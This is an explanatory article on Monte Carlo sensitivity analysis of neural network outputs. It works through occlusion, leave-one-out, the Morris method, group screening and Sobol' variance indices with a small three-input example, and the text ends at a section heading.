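# Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis of neural network outputs to inputs and input combinations

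## Inputs, outputs and random perturbation

Sensitivity analysis studies how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. In Monte Carlo sensitivity analysis, an analyst runs the model many times with randomly changed inputs and uses the recorded outputs to estimate how strongly each output responds to each input and to inputs that change together. Engineers and environmental scientists developed the technique for simulations of physical systems. It also works for neural networks because it only requires running the model.

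A black-box method needs a network's outputs but not its weights or derivatives. Fel, Cadène and colleagues pointed out in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) that companies often use networks that a third party supplies through a web interface, where a black-box method may be the only kind available.

### The network as a function

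Once training has fixed its weights, a neural network is a function that turns d input numbers into k output numbers. The inputs may be the pixel intensities of an image, the entries in a patient's record or the numerical codes of the words in a prompt. For example, the diabetes network in Miao and Matveev's *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) has eight inputs, including glucose level, body mass index and age, and one output between 0 and 1 that predicts the diagnosis.

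A forward pass evaluates this function once on one input, working through the network layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The diabetes network has ten such units between its eight inputs and its output. One forward pass yields all k outputs, and the same input normally yields the same outputs every time. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis*, by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues, counts this repeatability among the main differences between computer experiments and laboratory ones. With no measurement noise to average out, any difference between two outputs comes from the difference between the two inputs.

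A sensitivity map is a table of scores with a row for each of the k outputs and a column for each of the d inputs. The diabetes network's map has one row and eight columns. An image classifier with ten classes and colour images of 32 by 32 pixels has a 10 by 3,072 map, since each pixel has three colour values. Arranging one row of that map in the shape of the image produces a heatmap.

Derivatives offer another way to fill the table. A backward pass is one run of backpropagation, which starts from a single output and applies the chain rule step by step towards the inputs, using intermediate values stored during the forward pass. The survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) states that one backward pass produces the derivatives of one scalar output with respect to all d inputs. These derivatives form one row of the map, so k rows take k backward passes. Each pass takes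 a small multiple of the computation needed for one evaluation, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026).

A sensitivity map holds the network's weights fixed and differentiates an output with respect to the inputs, whereas backpropagation in training differentiates the prediction error with respect to the weights. Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz (2020) define sensitivity this way in *NeuralSens*, a package for the statistical language R, as the derivative of one output with respect to one input at one data sample. Scoring inputs by such derivatives, at one point or averaged over several, is called gradient-based attribution.

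### A single number to explain

Each row of the map refers to one scalar output. This output is easy to choose for a classifier. The analyst takes the score or probability of one class, such as "lynx", and asks which pixels affect it.

Text generators are harder to analyze because their output is a string of words rather than a number. The usual solution is to fix an answer in advance and measure how probable the model makes it. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position they assign a probability to every possible next token. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the score of a fixed answer as the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, each given the prompt and the answer so far. For example, if an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its score is ln(0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9) = ln 0.36,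 or about −1.02. If deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers only the first probability, to 0.1, the score falls by about 1.61 to ln 0.072, or about −2.63.

Because the answer stays fixed, the model does not need to generate text, and each changed prompt takes one forward pass over the prompt and answer together. The analyst can also score only part of a response, such as the final answer without the reasoning before it, and give each part its own row in the map. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) likewise scores a prompt token by how much it raises the probability of the given response. A fall in log-probability means that the stored answer has become less likely, but the analyst would have to run the generator again to see what the model would write instead.

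### A three-input example

A function small enough to check by hand will serve as the running example. Its inputs x1, x2 and x3 are independent of one another, each with a uniform distribution on [−1, 1]. It has two outputs:

y1 = x1 + 2·x2·x3

y2 = x2

The input x1 affects y1 on its own. The inputs x2 and x3 affect y1 only through their product, so the effect of changing x2 depends on the value of x3.

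A backward pass from y1 gives the derivatives 1, 2·x3 and 2·x2 with respect to x1, x2 and x3. At the origin, where all three inputs are 0, the gradient is (1, 0, 0), so x2 and x3 look irrelevant to y1. But with x1 = 0 and x3 = 1, moving x2 from −1 to 1 takes y1 from −2 to 2, twice the change that x1 can produce over its whole range. The derivatives at the origin are correct, but they describe only very small movements, for which the product of x2 and x3 is negligible. For example, setting both to 0.01 changes y1 by only 0.0002.

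### Local and global sensitivity

The gradient at the origin is a local measure because it describes sensitivity at one point in the input space. Global sensitivity analysis varies the inputs together and treats them as random variables. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues draw this distinction in *Position Paper* (2023) and add that global sensitivity, unlike local sensitivity, has no single agreed definition. One simple global score is the average absolute change in an output when the analyst sets one input to 0 and leaves the others at randomly drawn values. For x1 that is the average of |x1|, which is 0.5. For x2 it is the average of |2·x2·x3|, or 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and x3 has the same score by symmetry.

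| Output and measure | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1, derivative at the origin | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| y1, average change when the input is set to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y2, derivative at the origin | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y2, average change when the input is set to 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two measures have different scales, so values can only be compared within a row. Both give the same important input for y2, which is a straight line, but they give conflicting results for two of the three inputs for y1.

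A global score depends on both the function and the perturbation distribution, which is the probability distribution from which the analyst draws the changed inputs. If x3 ranged only over [−0.1, 0.1], the score of x2 for y1 would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, even though the function would not change.

Explanations of a single image or prompt fall somewhere between local and global. The analyst starts from one particular input and perturbs many parts of it at once, often with a mask, a vector saying which parts to keep and which to replace. In one scheme that Fel and colleagues describe, each part i has a random mask value m_i between 0 and 1, and the network receives

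m_i·x_i + (1 − m_i)·μ

in place of x_i. Here μ is the baseline value, for example the intensity of a black pixel. A mask value of 1 keeps the part as it was, 0 replaces it completely, and 0.5 puts it halfway. The inputs vary jointly and over large distances, as in a global analysis, but every result is about this one image and its altered versions.

### Single inputs and groups

Changing one pixel out of thousands rarely changes a classification, and a map with a score for every token of a long prompt is hard to read. Analysts therefore often treat a group of pixels or tokens as one input, such as a patch of neighbouring pixels, a sentence or a retrieved document. Grouping also reduces the number of sensitivities to estimate. Dividing a 32 by 32 pixel image into 4 by 4 blocks, for example, reduces the number of inputs from 1,024 to 64.

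A group's score is generally not the sum of its members' scores. In the example, setting x2 and x3 to 0 together moves y1 by 0.5 on average, the same as setting either of them to 0 alone, but the separate scores add up to 1. The difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects is called an interaction. The joint effect can also be larger than the sum. Fel and colleagues describe a face where covering one feature, such as an eye, barely affects the prediction, but covering two changes it substantially. Some methods define the scores so that they always add up. The token scores of Liang and colleagues sum to the measured effect of masking all the chosen tokens together, so a sentence's score is the sum of its tokens' scores. This is the sentence's share of the total effect, which may differ from the effect of masking that sentence alone.

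### Monte Carlo averages and their error

The averages in the table came from a formula. A real network has no such formula, so the analyst estimates the average by sampling. To score x2 for y1, the analyst draws random values for the inputs, runs one forward pass on them and a second with x2 set to 0, and records the absolute difference. Four draws of (x2, x3) might be (0.5, −0.8), (−0.3, 0.4), (0.9, 0.6) and (−0.7, −0.1). The differences are 0.80, 0.24, 1.08 and 0.14, and their mean is 0.565, compared with a true value of 0.5.

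How far off such an estimate tends to be follows from two facts about variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The variances of independent draws add up, so the sum of N draws, each with variance σ², has variance N·σ². Dividing the sum by N to get the mean divides the variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The typical error, or standard error, is the square root of this:

standard error = σ / √N

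In the example, σ² is 4/9 − 1/4 = 7/36, so σ is about 0.44. The standard error is about 0.22 with 4 draws, 0.044 with 100 and 0.0044 with 10,000. Each additional correct decimal place requires a hundred times as many forward passes. In practice σ is also unknown, but the analyst can estimate it from the same draws and report an interval of about two standard errors on each side of the mean.

The number of inputs does not appear in the formula. This is the main advantage of random sampling over a regular grid, where ten values for each input mean 1,000 evaluations for three inputs and 100 million for eight. The same forward passes also serve every output, so calculating the difference in y2 as well as y1 requires no extra passes. However, each input needs its own score and, in the simple scheme above, its own set of altered forward passes, so a thousand samples for each of 3,072 pixel values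 would take more than three million passes. A larger sample makes the estimates more precise for the chosen perturbation distribution, but it does not correct a poor choice of distribution.

Miao and Matveev raised the sample size for their diabetes network from 128 to 65,536 points. The confidence intervals around the eight inputs' scores narrowed until the scores for glucose, body mass index and age were clearly separated from those of the other five. The points were quasi-random, placed by a rule that spreads them more evenly than chance would. With such points, the error for smooth functions usually falls faster than 1/√N, where N is the sample size. Even so, Miao and Matveev concluded that a small network needs a large number of points.

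### From physical simulations to neural networks

*An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) traces the field's statistical roots to a measure of nonlinear association that Karl Pearson proposed in 1905 and to Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments in the 1920s and 1930s. In the 1980s cheaper computing let researchers run complex simulations on randomly drawn inputs, and modellers of nuclear waste disposal were soon comparing their results on shared benchmarks. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' (1926–2025) developed the central tool. In *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* (1990), he proved that a function splits into terms depending on one input, on two inputs and so on, and proposed a Monte Carlo algorithm for estimating the function's sensitivity to any group of variables. The resulting indices divide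 the variance of an output among the inputs. The first problems were small, with four or eight variables in the models that Saltelli and Sobol' studied in *Sensitivity analysis for nonlinear mathematical models* (1995).

Neural network researchers were working on the same question by then, mostly without reference to this literature. Razavi and colleagues cite studies from 1995 onwards that changed a network's inputs one at a time or computed its partial derivatives, and Pizarroso and colleagues describe a method from 1999 that adds random noise to one input while holding the others constant. Scholbeck and colleagues criticize machine learning researchers for redeveloping ideas that sensitivity analysts already had, including splitting a function into lower-dimensional terms, which goes back to a 1948 paper by Wassily Hoeffding. The two fields have since moved closer together, though there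 is some disagreement about how well the older methods scale to large networks. Miao and Matveev call Sobol' analysis practically impossible for large image networks, so they changed one pixel at a time instead. Fel and colleagues had already applied it to large image classifiers in 2021 by masking regions of the image instead of single pixels.

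## Changing one input at a time

The simplest way to fill a sensitivity map is to run the network on one starting input, then change each of the input's d components in turn, restoring each one before changing the next. A component's score is the difference between the starting output and the output after the change. This takes d + 1 forward passes, one for the starting input and one for each change.

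### Occlusion and leave-one-out

Occlusion applies this scheme to images by covering one region at a time. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2014), used it to check whether a classifier responds to the object in a photograph or to its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In their examples the probability dropped sharply when the square covered the object. As a formula, the score of a region U for class c is

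score(U) = z_c(x) − z_c(x with U replaced by the baseline value)

where z_c is the network's output for that class. The region can be a single pixel, but according to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) a pixel-by-pixel map can take several hours per image. Analysts can cover patches of 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 pixels instead, which makes the map coarser. The best patch size depends on the size of the important features. Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison (2021), in *Believe The HiPe*, point out that the analyst cannot know this beforehand and may have to repeat the procedure with several sizes.

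Miao and Matveev added a small amount ε to one colour value of one pixel at a time and mapped the effect on each of the five convolutional blocks of VGG-16, an image classifier. For pictures of airplanes, the maps for red, green and blue differed clearly in the first block but looked alike by the fourth, which suggests that the later blocks depend little on colour. Miao and Matveev wrote that they could draw few firm conclusions from the maps. When ε is small, each map is nearly proportional to the derivatives, which one backward pass per block would compute.

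For text, the analyst leaves out one word or passage at a time. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased single words from film reviews and scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. The word "greatest" scored 9.5 in their most accurate network and 0.7 in their least accurate. Some words had negative scores because the network did better without them, such as "skip" in the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity".

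Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, applied leave-one-out to the documents that a language model receives with a question. A sentence's score is the fall in the log-probability of the model's original answer when that sentence is removed. Scoring every sentence in a long context can take far more computation than generating the answer. Reusing the model's intermediate results for the text before the removed sentence, which do not change, made the procedure about 1.6 times faster. The scores can also be computed with a smaller model of the same family. On a question-answering dataset, sentence scores from a model with 8 billion parameters correlated at 0.94 with those from a model with 70 billion.

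### The limits of a single starting point

In the three-input example, y1 = x1 + 2·x2·x3. The analyst starts from the origin, where y1 is 0, and moves each input to 1 and back. Moving x1 changes y1 by 1. Moving x2 changes nothing because x3 is still 0, and the same is true in reverse for x3. After four runs, x2 and x3 both have a score of zero. A larger step would not help here because the product is zero whenever either factor is zero, though it would correct many of the errors a derivative makes.

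The lecture slides *Experimental Design for Simulation* illustrate the same mistake with a simulated game of capture the flag, in which changing one factor at a time suggests that neither speed nor stealth matters. Fel and colleagues make this objection to occlusion, which cannot account for the joint effect of several image regions. Leave-one-out has a similar problem with repeated information. If two sentences in a prompt state the same fact, removing either one may leave the answer as likely as before, so both could score near zero even if the answer depends entirely on that fact.

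More inputs make the problem worse. When the analyst starts at the centre of a cube and moves one input at a time, every point visited lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills 52% of the cube with three inputs, but only 0.25% with ten.

### The Morris method

The statistician Max Morris proposed repeating the scheme from many random starting points in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991). The method works as follows:

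1. Draw a random starting point and run the model on it.
2. Pick one input at random, move it up or down by a step of length Δ, and run the model again.
3. Leave that input at its new value, pick another and move it in the same way, until every input has moved once.
4. Divide each change in the output by the step that produced it, counting a downward step as negative. The result is the elementary effect of that input.
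5. Repeat from r different starting points.

The path from one starting point is called a trajectory. It takes d + 1 runs and yields one elementary effect for each of the d inputs. Measuring each effect with a separate pair of runs would take 2d runs, but in a trajectory each run between the first and last is used in two comparisons. In total, r trajectories take r(d + 1) runs. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) reports that Morris used 3 or 4 trajectories and that later authors discussed 10 to 50.

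Here is one trajectory for y1 with a step of length 1:

| Run | x1 | x2 | x3 | y1 | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.5 | −0.4 | |
| Move x2 up | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 for x2 |
| Move x1 down | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 1.0 for x1 |
| Move x3 down | −0.8 | 0.4 | −0.5 | −1.2 | 0.8 for x3 |

Three statistics summarize the r effects of each input i, where EE_ij is its effect on trajectory j:

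mean: μ_i = (1/r) · Σ_j EE_ij

mean absolute value: μ*_i = (1/r) · Σ_j |EE_ij|

standard deviation: σ_i = √( Σ_j (EE_ij − μ_i)² / (r − 1) )

The mean absolute value, a later addition to the method, prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. If x3 is −0.9 when x2 moves on a second trajectory, the effect of x2 is −1.8. The mean of 1.0 and −1.8 is −0.4, but their mean absolute value is 1.4.

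The exact values for y1 are easy to find if the starting points are uniform on [−1, 1] and each input moves up by 1 if it starts in the lower half of its range and down by 1 if it starts in the upper half. This rule keeps every input uniformly distributed along the trajectory. The effect of x1 is always 1. The effect of x2 is 2·x3, which is uniform between −2 and 2, so it has mean 0, mean absolute value 1 and standard deviation 2/√3, or about 1.15.

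| Output and input | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1, x1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| y1, x2 | 0 | 1 | 1.15 |
| y1, x3 | 0 | 1 | 1.15 |
| y2, x2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The other two inputs have only zeros for y2. The method therefore finds the two inputs that the single starting point missed. With ten trajectories, the mean absolute value for x2 has a standard error of 0.18, so 40 runs are enough to distinguish this value from zero but not to rank x2 reliably against an input with a score of 1.2.

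Morris's own version places the starting points on a grid with a few levels per input. With four levels (−1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1), the mean absolute value for x2 rises to 1.33 and the standard deviation to 1.49, because half of the grid points lie at the ends of the range. Such figures are good for sorting inputs but are not precise measurements.

### Reading the spread

*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) uses these statistics to sort inputs into three groups. Inputs with a small mean absolute value have negligible effects. Inputs with a large mean absolute value and a small standard deviation have straight-line effects that do not depend on the other inputs. The remaining inputs have a large standard deviation, and their effects are curved, involve interactions, or both.

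The standard deviation cannot separate curvature from interaction because it only measures how much an effect varies between starting points. The effect of x2 may vary because x3 has changed or because x2 itself starts from a different value. For example, if 2·x2·x3 in y1 is replaced with 2·x2², which contains no interaction, moving x2 from a to a + 1 has the effect 4a + 2. As a ranges from −1 to 0, this effect is again uniform between −2 and 2, so x2 has the same three statistics as before.

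An interaction makes the effects of at least two inputs vary, so if only one input has a large spread, its effect must be curved. But when ten inputs have large spreads, the analyst cannot tell from the statistics which of the 45 possible pairs interact. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) even describes the Morris method as unable to detect interactions. The method can show that an effect is not a simple straight line, but the analyst needs further runs to find out why.

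### Tests on formulas and networks

Woods and Lewis tested the method on two formulas with 20 inputs each, so they knew which inputs mattered. They picked out the important inputs by eye from plots of the standard deviation against the mean absolute value. In the first formula, the method found three of the six important inputs with 42 runs and five with 84. Even with 210 runs it missed the sixth, which changed the output by only 1 over its whole range, less than any of the other five. In the second formula, it found eight of the ten important inputs with 42 runs and all ten with 84. It never selected an unimportant input. Woods and Lewis judged it the most effective and robust of the six screening methods they compared.

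Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, ran a ten-input model of material strength 44 times, in four trajectories. One input stood out in both mean and spread, and two others were noticeable. The same three inputs ranked highest in a variance-based analysis with two million runs.

There is less evidence on neural networks. The most detailed application is to a Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting network that predicted COVID-19 cases in 3,142 US counties. According to *Validation, Robustness, and Accuracy of Perturbation-Based Sensitivity Analysis Methods* (2024), the network used 13 days of data to predict the next 15, and the analysis ranked eight age groups by how strongly their population figures affected the predictions. *Interpreting County Level COVID-19 Infection and Feature Sensitivity* (2022) adapted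 the method to such data by summing the changes in output and dividing by the step and by the number of counties and days. *Population Age Group Sensitivity for COVID-19 Infections with Deep Learning* (2023) then multiplied each score by the standard deviation of the input. Without this correction, an input that hardly varies in the data could rank high only because the network would respond strongly to a change that never occurs.

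The researchers compared the resulting ranking with reported cases in each age group. This comparison tests the network and the sensitivity method together. If the ranking did not match the case numbers, the scores might still correctly describe a network that had learned the wrong relationship.

*A Mechanism and Optimization Study on the Impact of Information Density* (2026) applied the Morris method and variance-based analysis to two networks that find names in text, and the two methods gave highly consistent results. However, the inputs were properties of the datasets, such as information density, and the output was the networks' performance, so the agreement does not show how well the Morris method works for the pixels or words that a network receives.

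### Screening groups of inputs

Even d + 1 runs are too many for some problems. Group screening perturbs many inputs together, discards the groups that have little effect, and splits the others. Woods and Lewis trace the idea to pooling blood samples, where one negative test clears everyone in the pool.

In sequential bifurcation, the analyst runs the model with all inputs at a low value and then with all inputs at a high value. If the output rises, a third run sets only half of the inputs high. The rise from the first run to the third is the effect of that half, and the remaining rise is the effect of the other half. The analyst then splits any half whose effect exceeds a threshold, and each split takes one more run. If only one of 64 image blocks matters, six splits find it, so the search takes 8 runs instead of the 65 needed to test each block separately.

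The scheme assumes that all effects have the same sign and that the inputs do not interact in important ways. Applied to y1 with a low value of −1 and a high value of 1, it finds x1 but discards x2 and x3 as a group, because 2·x2·x3 equals 2 whether both are low or both are high. With a low value of 0, the group passes the first test, but the next split attributes the whole effect of 2 to whichever input the analyst raises second. The scheme can also discard two inputs whose separate effects have opposite signs and cancel. Woods and Lewis consider the same-sign assumption reasonable for many simulations, where the analyst often knows the direction of each effect, and say that the risk can be modest when few inputs matter. Li and colleagues found negative word scores, which suggests that the assumption is less safe for text.

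Group screening has nevertheless worked well on some networks. Cooper and colleagues cover large overlapping regions of an image, replace each with its average colour and record how far the class score falls. They split the regions where the fall exceeds a threshold and repeat the process down to regions of 4 by 4 pixels. This took about one second per image, versus about 25 seconds for a method that uses 8,000 random masks, and the resulting maps were of similar quality. They acknowledge that the procedure misses cases where two distant objects, such as a microwave and an oven, have a joint effect larger than the sum of their separate effects.

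Liu and colleagues do the same with text by first removing whole paragraphs, then scoring only the sentences in the paragraphs that mattered most. For ten paragraphs of five sentences each, keeping the top two paragraphs takes 22 passes instead of 51, and half of those use a much shorter prompt. The effect of removing a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' scores, so cancellation and interaction within paragraphs were rarely a problem in that dataset. The correlation doesn't measure interactions between sentences in different paragraphs.

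### When the simple schemes suffice

Changing one input at a time from a single starting point is enough when the question is about that point, such as whether a model would still give the same answer without a certain document. It is also enough when the inputs' effects are additive, though the d + 1 runs alone cannot confirm this.

The Morris method is well suited to finding which of a model's many inputs can be ignored. Ten trajectories take 650 forward passes for an image divided into 64 blocks and 30,730 for one with 3,072 separate colour values. *A Mathematical Model of Hematopoiesis during Systemic Infection* (2025) explains that a Morris screening is usually followed by a more precise variance-based analysis of the remaining inputs. The main danger is discarding an input that affects the output only in a small part of its range. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes an adaptive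 variant that reduces this risk by taking extra samples for the inputs that seem unimportant.

The inputs must also be free to vary separately. In *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026), a study of a human physiology simulator, some steps changed more than one input because the gap between the two blood pressure readings was limited. A separate statistical analysis of the same data still found largely the same three leading inputs. Words in a sentence and neighbouring pixels depend on each other much more strongly, so changing one alone often produces an input unlike any in the training data.

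## Dividing the variance of an output among its inputs

The Morris method shows that x2 and x3 matter to y1, but not whether their effects are curved or depend on each other. Sobol' indices can show this because they split the variance of an output into a share for each input acting alone and a share for each combination of inputs. Computing them takes many more forward passes than the Morris method, and the standard version requires inputs that vary independently.

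### Splitting a function into separate effects

Suppose the inputs are independent and the output y = f(x) has a finite variance. Then f is a sum of terms that involve no inputs, one input, two inputs and so on:

f(x) = f0 + Σ f_i(x_i) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j) + … + f_12…d(x1, …, xd)

The terms are averages with the smaller terms subtracted:

f0 = E[y]

f_i(x_i) = E[y | x_i] − f0

f_ij(x_i, x_j) = E[y | x_i, x_j] − f_i(x_i) − f_j(x_j) − f0

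Here E[y | x_i] is the average output when x_i is fixed and the other inputs vary at random. The term f_i is the main effect of x_i, and f_ij is the interaction between x_i and x_j. Terms for larger combinations follow the same pattern.

For y1 = x1 + 2·x2·x3, the average f0 is 0. With x1 fixed, the product averages to 0, so f1 = x1. With only x2 or only x3 fixed, both x1 and the product average to 0, so f2 = f3 = 0. With x2 and x3 both fixed, x1 averages to 0, so f23 = 2·x2·x3. All the other terms are 0.

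The terms are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two different terms averages to 0. This is because every term after f0 averages to 0 over any one of its own inputs, whatever the values of the others. For example, 2·x2·x3 averages to 0 over x3 for every value of x2. For any two different terms, at least one input appears in only one of them. Averaging the product over that input first gives 0, because the other term stays constant, so the average over all inputs is also 0. Fel and colleagues add that orthogonality makes the decomposition unique.

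This argument holds only if the inputs are independent, because otherwise fixing one input changes the distribution of the rest. With dependent inputs, the terms are only hierarchically orthogonal, according to *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026), and the simple split of the variance no longer holds.

To get from the function to its variance, subtract f0 from both sides, square both sides and take the average. The left side becomes the variance of y. On the right, the products of different terms vanish and only the squares remain:

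Var(y) = Σ V_i + Σ V_ij + … + V_12…d

where V_i is the variance of f_i, V_ij the variance of f_ij, and so on. A uniform input on [−1, 1] has variance 1/3, so the term x1 contributes 1/3 to the variance of y1. The product x2·x3 has variance 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, and the factor 2 multiplies this by 4. The variance of y1 is therefore 1/3 + 4/9 = 7/9.

### First-order, second-order and total indices

Dividing each part by the total variance gives the Sobol' indices, which add up to 1. The first-order index is

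S_i = V_i / Var(y) = Var(E[y | x_i]) / Var(y)

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) explain the first-order index S_i with a scatterplot in *sensobol*. They plot y against x_i, cut the horizontal axis into narrow bins and mark the mean of y in each bin. The variance of these means, as a share of the total variance, is approximately S_i. S_i is also the average share of the variance that would disappear if x_i were known. In a plot of y1 against x2, the points spread out towards both ends, but the mean in every bin is close to 0, so the first-order index of x2 is 0.

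The second-order index S_ij = V_ij / Var(y) is the share of the output's variance due to the interaction between inputs i and j. The full list of indices quickly becomes too long to estimate as the number of inputs grows, since d inputs have 2^d − 1 combinations. Ten inputs have 1,023, and an image divided into 64 blocks has more than 10^19.

Toshimitsu Homma and Andrea Saltelli proposed a shorter summary in 1996. The total index T_i adds up the indices of all combinations that include x_i:

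T_i = E[Var(y | x_~i)] / Var(y)

where x_~i stands for all inputs except x_i. The numerator is the variance that remains, on average, when every other input is known. With both kinds of index, the sensitivity map of the three-input example is complete:

| Output and index | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1, first-order | 3/7 | 0 | 0 |
| y1, total | 3/7 | 4/7 | 4/7 |
| y2, first-order | 0 | 1 | 0 |
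| y2, total | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The only other non-zero index is S_23 = 4/7 for y1. The total indices for y1 add up to 11/7 because the interaction counts once for x2 and once for x3.

First-order indices help an analyst decide which input to fix first to reduce the variance. Total indices help the analyst decide which inputs to ignore, since an input with a total index of 0 does not affect the output, except possibly on a set of inputs with probability 0. Ignoring x2 because of its first-order index would be a serious mistake.

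The gap between an input's total and first-order indices measures how much the input takes part in interactions, but not which inputs it interacts with. For y1 this is obvious because only x2 and x3 have a gap. If 2·x2² replaces 2·x2·x3, the Morris statistics for x2 stay the same, but its first-order and total indices both become 16/31. Because the two indices are equal, the effect of x2 is curved and involves no interaction.

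Indices have no sign, so they do not show whether raising an input raises or lowers the output. Because each row consists of shares, an output that hardly varies can have indices as large as one that varies a lot. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025) point out in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* that an index does not distinguish a steady rise from a threshold. They recommend plotting the output against one input, with a separate curve for each setting of the others. When y1 is plotted against x2 in this way, the separate curves are straight lines with slopes from −2 to 2, and their average is flat.

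Variance may also be the wrong summary for outputs with very skewed distributions or several peaks, as Puy and colleagues warn. Class probabilities that cluster near 0 and 1 can have such distributions. Taking the logarithm of the odds spreads these values out, but the indices then divide the variance of the log-odds, and the shares may be different.

### Replacing nested loops with pairs of runs

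An analyst can estimate S_i directly from its definition with a nested loop. The outer loop draws many values of x_i, and for each one the inner loop averages the output over n draws of the other inputs. The variance of these averages estimates V_i. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that this estimate is too high by (Var(y) − V_i)/n on average. With ten inner draws, x2 would have an apparent first-order index of about 0.1 for y1 instead of 0. Even with the best balance between the two loops, reducing the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many runs, compared with 100 times for an ordinary Monte Carlo average.

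Using pairs of runs avoids the inner loop. Half the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution equals, on average, the variance of that distribution. So if two runs share every input except x_i, half the squared difference between their outputs averages to E[Var(y | x_~i)], the numerator of the total index. If they share only x_i, it averages to E[Var(y | x_i)], which is Var(y) − V_i. Keeping some inputs and redrawing the others is called pick-freeze.

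The following scheme, which Puy and colleagues describe, produces both kinds of pair from the same runs:

1. Draw a table with N rows and 2d columns of random input values. The left half is matrix A and the right half is matrix B, so each has one complete input per row.
2. For each input i, copy A and replace its column i with column i of B. Call this hybrid matrix AB_i.
3. Run the network on every row of A, B and the d hybrid matrices. This takes N(d + 2) forward passes.
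4. Estimate Var(y) from the outputs for A and B.
5. Calculate the indices with Jansen's estimators, named after Michiel Jansen, who published them in 1999:

T_i ≈ (1/2N) · Σ_v (f(A)_v − f(AB_i)_v)² / Var(y)

S_i ≈ 1 − (1/2N) · Σ_v (f(B)_v − f(AB_i)_v)² / Var(y)

The subscript v is the row number. Here is one row of the example, with all five runs:

| Run | x1 | x2 | x3 | y1 | y2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
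| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | −0.4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| A with x1 from B | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 0.5 |
| A with x2 from B | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| A with x3 from B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Replacing x2 moves y1 from 0 to −0.5, and half the squared difference is 0.125. The average of these terms tends to 4/9, which is divided by the variance of 7/9 to give x2 a total index of 4/7. For the first-order index of x1, the analyst compares B with the hybrid that shares its x1. The outputs are 0.6 and −0.9, and half their squared difference is 1.125. The average of these terms also tends to 4/9, so the index tends to 1 − 4/7 = 3/7.

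With N = 1,000, which takes 5,000 forward passes, the standard error is about 0.03 for the total index of x2 for y1 and about 0.045 for its first-order index.

The total-index formula is closely related to the Morris method, and *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes the terms in the formula's sum as elementary effects. The main changes are that the steps have random lengths and the formula squares the differences. More precise estimates need more runs. With N = 1,000, an image divided into 64 blocks needs 66,000 forward passes, about 100 times as many as ten Morris trajectories.

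There are many other formulas for the same indices. *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) compared several of them while randomly varying the test function, the number of inputs, the sample size and other settings, so that the result depended less on any one benchmark. Jansen's estimator was among the most accurate both for ranking inputs and for approximating their true indices.

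### More outputs and pairs of inputs

The same runs again give the indices for every output. In the row above, replacing x2 moves y2 from 0.5 to 1, which contributes a term of 0.125 to an average that tends to 1/3. Replacing x1 or x3 leaves y2 unchanged in every row, so their estimated total indices are exactly 0. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, has a function for Sobol' indices that returns one sensitivity map of first-order indices and one of total indices. The precision can still differ between outputs, so a sample large enough for one may be too small for another.

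Second-order indices require d more hybrid matrices, each a copy of B with one column from A. For example, the copy of A with x2 from B and the copy of B with x3 from A share the same x2 and x3 but differ in every other input. Half the squared difference between their outputs therefore averages to the variance that remains when x2 and x3 are known. Subtracting this from the total variance gives the part that the two inputs explain together, and subtracting their first-order parts leaves V_23.

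Estimating second-order indices as well raises the number of runs from N(d + 2) to N(2d + 2), according to R Documentation's *Monte Carlo Estimation of Sobol' Indices based on Saltelli schemes*. For 64 blocks and N = 1,000, covering all 2,016 pairs takes 130,000 forward passes instead of 66,000. However, each second-order estimate combines the errors of three other estimates, and most of the 2,016 true values are likely to be very small, so the strongest pairs may not stand out from the noise even with the extra runs.

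### Evenly spread points

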